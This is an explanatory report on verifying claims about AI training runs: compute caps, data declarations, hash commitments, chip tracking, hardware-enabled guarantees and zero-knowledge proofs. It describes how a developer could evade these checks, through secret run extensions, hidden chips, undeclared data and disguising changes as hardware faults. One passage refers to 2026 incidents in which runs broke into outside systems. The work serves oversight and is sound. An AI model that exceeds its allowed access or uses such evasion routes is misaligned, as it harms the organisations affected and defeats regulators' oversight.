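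The test takes little compute because the verifier only runs the model on a sample of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that, with a 1 per cent sample, their new tests would use 1.3 per cent of the training compute, which would cost $1.3 million in the example. They tried the tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and examined published checkpoints from models with up to 1 billion parameters. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two different runs or contained made-up checkpoints. They also flagged segments in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

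Extra data is harder to detect, because a verifier can't test the model's memory of documents the verifier has never seen. When the researchers secretly added 5 per cent computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment exposed the addition. They concede that someone who added a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection. But if the developer in the example mixed 40 per cent more text into the entire run, every segment would be false.

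Somebody may find an attack that defeats these tests, since they are not mathematical proofs. The example model is also 400 times larger than any model they were tried on, although the memory effect grew stronger as models got larger. Reinforcement learning is a more serious gap, because the developer can't hash in advance the text the model will generate during the run, so the defence against tailored examples doesn't work.

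### Rounding and hardware errors

Even an honest developer may get a slightly different result when it repeats a calculation. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant figures, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A training run contains a huge number of these sums, and different chips perform them in different orders.

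*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that repeating a training run on the same type of chip gave identical models, while using different types gave fundamentally different ones. The paper's method is to calculate at higher precision, round every intermediate result, and have the auditor follow the trainer's rounding decisions. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip gave identical results, both for training an image model and for fine-tuning GPT-2.

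If the verifier has the same type of chip as the developer, it can instead use software that always adds numbers in the same order. In a June 2026 preprint, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang found that this slowed the training of a model with 7 billion parameters on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The slowdown would be greater with some ways of dividing a larger model between chips.

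The verifier could also allow a small difference between the two results. That would be simpler, but a cheat could hide small changes inside the allowance.

Hardware faults make an exact match unlikely at full scale anyway. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that chips silently corrupt a calculation about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. The example run takes 50 million chip-hours, so it would contain 500 to 5,000 such errors, or roughly one to several an hour. A verifier that treated every mismatch as fraud would repeatedly accuse honest developers. It would instead have to investigate each mismatch, and nobody yet has a reliable test for distinguishing a hardware fault from a deliberate change disguised as one.

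### Looking for undeclared runs

A developer could document the example run perfectly and carry out a second one in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes checking declared uses of chips from ruling out undeclared ones. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for all the work in known data centres and establish that there are no hidden data centres.

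Compute accounting covers the known data centres. The developer keeps a register of what every chip did, and the verifier checks the entries to establish that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation.

Suppose the developer owns 100,000 chips and uses half of them for the certified run. It says that, during those 42 days, 30,000 others served customers, 15,000 ran small experiments and 5,000 stood idle. The verifier confirms what the first two groups did but can't be sure that the last 5,000 chips were idle. Even if all 5,000 had secretly worked on the model at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would have added only 0.72×10^25 FLOP, bringing the total to 7.9×10^25, still within the cap.

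If the verifier could not confirm that the 30,000 chips were serving customers, the worst case would be 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and it could not use the accounts to rule out a violation. In this example, the verifier can rule one out only if no more than about 19,000 chips are unexplained.

The argument also depends on how efficiently the chips worked. If the developer declared 40 per cent of peak speed but the chips achieved 50, the worst case with 5,000 unexplained chips would rise to 9.9×10^25 FLOP, barely under the cap. Baker and colleagues say compute accounting needs more research, including better estimates of achievable efficiency and of the power a given job should draw.

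Shavit designed a way to check the register against the chips. At random moments, software built into each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explained every hash they found.

The detection formula also applies here, with f as the share of chips holding an incriminating hash. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average and the developer in the example extends the run by 17 days, about 82 per cent of the chips in the run will save at least one hash during the extension. The run uses half of the developer's chips, so f is about 41 per cent, and inspecting five chips gives a 93 per cent chance of finding evidence.

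This works so well because any hash from after day 42, when the certified run ends, is suspicious. Without a certificate, only hashes from after the run crossed 10^26 FLOP would show a breach. The extended run spends 11 hours above that cap, so the same five inspections would have about an 11 per cent chance of catching it. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit.

The scheme needs chips with secure logging software, which many existing chips can't support. Shavit also had no reliable way to recognise non-AI work, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips until somebody finds a way to do so. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that inspectors could monitor.

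### Hidden chips

Verification has to continue after the certified run ends, because the developer could copy the finished model to hidden chips and keep training it. With another 5,000 chips that nobody knows about, the developer would need more than a year to carry out the example run from the beginning, but could add enough training to the finished model to break the cap in about 160 days.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one run across several sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting known data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Chips could eventually report their own locations, but a company that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the reports.

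New chips are easier to count than the many sold before anyone kept records. A domestic regulator could at least compare the developer's register with purchase records and electricity bills. This comparison would probably reveal 50,000 chips missing from the register, but it might not reveal 5,000 rented through another company.

### Recognising what a chip is doing

Workload classification means inferring what chips are doing without reading the code. For example, power use and network traffic may differ between training a model and answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably be difficult against a well-resourced government trying to disguise its work. It might be feasible if inspectors could first read the code for a while to learn what each kind of job looks like.

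They consider it more promising to make large training runs physically impractical on chips reserved for serving customers. Engineers could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging updates, each about 800 gigabytes for the example model. A group that only sends text needs less than a megabyte for 100,000 tokens.

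The limit might weaken if developers find ways to train with less communication. It also wouldn't stop a group from generating text elsewhere for reinforcement learning. In the example, generation accounts for 0.72×10^25 FLOP, and its network traffic would look much like the traffic from answering customers.

### Six layers of checks

Since each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six:

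- **Chip features** that record or sign what the chip does.
- **Network taps**, devices that intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
- **Sensors** that measure quantities such as power use, combined with repeating some of the declared work.
- **Whistleblower programmes** for staff who know of a violation.
- **Interviews** with employees.
- **Intelligence work** by national agencies.

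Any one of these layers, fully developed, could reportedly verify compliance by itself. If three layers each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it 2.7 per cent of the time. In practice the failures would be related, because a developer planning to cheat would prepare for every layer.

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. In the example, dozens of people would probably notice a 17-day extension. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical layers can be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

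Their proposal is a working paper that is based partly on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. They had in mind agreements between states that might actively deceive each other, so a domestic regulator with powers to search and fine could rely on less extensive checks.

### Chips and platforms that sign records

Checking would be much easier if the computers produced records that the developer couldn't alter. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working version of such a system. A user uploads a dataset, a model and some settings, and the platform carries out the training itself. It then hashes the files and signs a list of all the inputs and outputs. In tests it reliably detected unauthorised changes and added negligible computing time.

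The user can't run any other code on the platform, which handles only a few standard tasks with tables and images. The signature is also only as trustworthy as the platform's operator. The developer in the example operates its own chips, so it would be vouching for itself. If the developer rented the chips, a cloud company could sign instead, though the company might not want to lose a $100 million customer.

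Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which encrypts the data they process and lets them sign a statement about the code they are running. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a government.

For stronger protection, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all the data going in and out. Trying to open the case would erase the secret key used for signing.

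In the example, the 50,000 guarantee processors could add up their records and sign a statement that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP. The verifier would learn that the model stayed under the limit, but not the exact total or anything about its design. The processors could also stop at the limit, or not run at all without a valid licence.

That would be far more reliable than asking the developer to stop its own run, but it would give great power to whoever sets the rules. An official could use that power to shut down a company for political reasons. Petrie and colleagues say the power could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

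The designs still face basic engineering problems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against physical attack, the privacy of chip owners, and the variety of chips and networks among the open challenges. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, but their estimate includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters.

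### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer prove that it trained the model as declared without revealing the weights or data. *zkDL* (2023) claimed to present the first such proof for deep learning, on models with at most tens of millions of parameters. Later systems can handle bigger models if the developer is only fine-tuning a small add-on. One took about 250 seconds to prove a single training step on a 13-billion-parameter model.

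*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would fail if the developer skipped an update, changed the settings or swapped in a forbidden document. The proof reveals only hashes, budgets and whether the training followed the data policy, so the documents stay hidden. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), developers can combine the proofs of many steps into one proof of the entire run. They can also prove something narrower, such as that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the work this takes does not grow with the length of the run.

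*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Cost is the larger obstacle. Proof systems normally work with exact whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals, so developers must convert the whole calculation into another form. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training. At that ratio, proving the $100 million example run would cost $50 trillion.

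### The 2026 blueprint

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim that a different design could bring the burden on the developer down to between 2 and 10 per cent of the cost of training. The savings come mostly from proving small random samples of the calculation instead of all of it. The method has four stages:

1. **Before the run**, the developer publishes a combined hash of the model's design, starting weights and dataset. It also commits to limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP, which the paper calls an ex-ante attestation.
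2. **At the start**, an auditor picks random documents from the hashed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the declared design.
3. **During the run**, the developer's chips keep publishing hashes of their intermediate results. A separate device hashes the data passing between servers, so the developer can't invent a calculation that never happened.
4. **When challenged**, the developer repeats part of a step and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the numbers match the published hashes.

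The auditor chooses which numbers to check only after the developer has published the hashes. With 4,605 random checks, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of the numbers is about 10^−20, by the same formula as before.

The attestation before the run is the closest thing in this research to a run certificate. Every proof carries a running total, F, which must satisfy

F(t) = F(t − 1) + compute used in step t, with F(t) ≤ the declared maximum

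If the developer in the example declared a maximum of 8.3×10^25 FLOP, it could not produce a valid proof for a step beyond that. The chips would keep working, but the auditor would know that something was wrong. If the developer tried to avoid this by secretly training on 40 per cent more data, about 29 per cent of the steps would use undeclared text, and 14 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of those steps.

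An overhead of 2 to 10 per cent would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of the example run. Most of that comes from making the chips add numbers in the same order, and this part is extrapolated from the measurements on eight chips. The paper estimates that hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, but the version its authors tested added 1.6 to 3.3 per cent. Proving one complete training step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, assuming a proof speed that the authors admit may be optimistic.

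Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months, by mid-2029. They also list thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which concerns backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a language model in the arithmetic that AI chips use. The researchers propose starting with a model of a million parameters, 400,000 times smaller than the example, and say that failure there would force them to redesign the whole method. The 36-month estimate looks optimistic while this problem remains unsolved.

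The blueprint also leaves out much of what leading developers do. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models, runs spread across several data centres, or data passing between chips in the same server. It could therefore cover most of the example's 7.2×10^25 FLOP of pre-training, but not the 2.88×10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning that may follow.

### Methods available now

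The table separates methods that a verifier could use today from those that researchers have tested on small models or only designed.

| Method | What it can show | What the verifier learns | Cost for the example run | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | The plan and data have not changed | Nothing until the developer opens a file | Very low | Usable now |
| Chip counts | How many chips are at known sites | Locations and numbers of chips | Inspectors' time | Usable now |
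| Compute accounting | Too few chip-hours remain for a violation | What every large group of chips did | Unknown | Basic records usable now, automated checks mostly unbuilt |
| Repeated segments | Declared data produced the declared checkpoints | Weights, data and code for those segments | $590,000 to $5.9 million | Tested on small models |
| Memory tests | The model trained on the declared data | Checkpoints and a sample of the data | About $1.3 million | Tested on small models |
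| Signed platform records | Which files went into and came out of a job | Hashes and a description of the job | Unknown at this scale | Tested on small models |
| Guarantee processors | Total compute stayed below a limit | Only the signed statement | Unknown | Designed |
| Zero-knowledge blueprint | The run followed its hashed plan and limits | Hashes and the model's approximate size | $2 million to $10 million | Designed, with some parts measured |

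A regulator could start now by requiring hashes before every large run, a register of chips, and enough stored checkpoints to repeat random segments later. Storing checkpoints is worth requiring even before repeating segments is a reliable check at this scale, because recreating a missing checkpoint takes a lot of compute.

### Claims that stay out of reach

Even if all these methods worked perfectly, the verifier could not check everything in the certificate. It could confirm that the example's pre-training used 7.2×10^25 FLOP and the declared data, and that no monitored chips did any further training.

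Such a check could establish that the developer ran the promised tests on the right checkpoint and reported the true scores. It could not confirm that the model lacks a dangerous ability, because the tests may be too weak to detect it. Likewise, a proof could show how many documents a filter flagged, but not how many it missed.

The verifier would also remain unsure where the training text came from, because a hash identifies the text but doesn't show whether people or an undeclared model wrote it. Compute accounting might reveal that model if the developer trained it on its own monitored chips. But if another company supplied the text, the verifier would have to investigate that company too.

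Runs that rely on outside sources, such as websites, physical experiments or human judgement, are also harder to check. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that, in a standard idealised model of cryptography, no zero-knowledge method can cover all calculations that use such sources. A method can cover them if the source digitally signs every answer. Human graders in a reinforcement-learning run could sign their ratings, but most websites don't sign their pages in this way. A signed rating could still be wrong, because the signature only shows who gave it.

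A verifier can only partly check whether a run obeyed a ban on touching outside systems. A device on the data centre's external connection could record any traffic passing through it, and the verifier could compare the record with the certificate. The device would miss traffic that left by a route nobody knew about. In the incidents of 2026, some of the outside organisations had not noticed the break-ins, so a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the run had obeyed the ban.

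No chip or proof can show what the signing officer knew. If the run goes 17 days over, the records will show the extension but not whether the officer had already agreed to it when signing. To find that out, an investigator would have to read the company's emails and question its staff.
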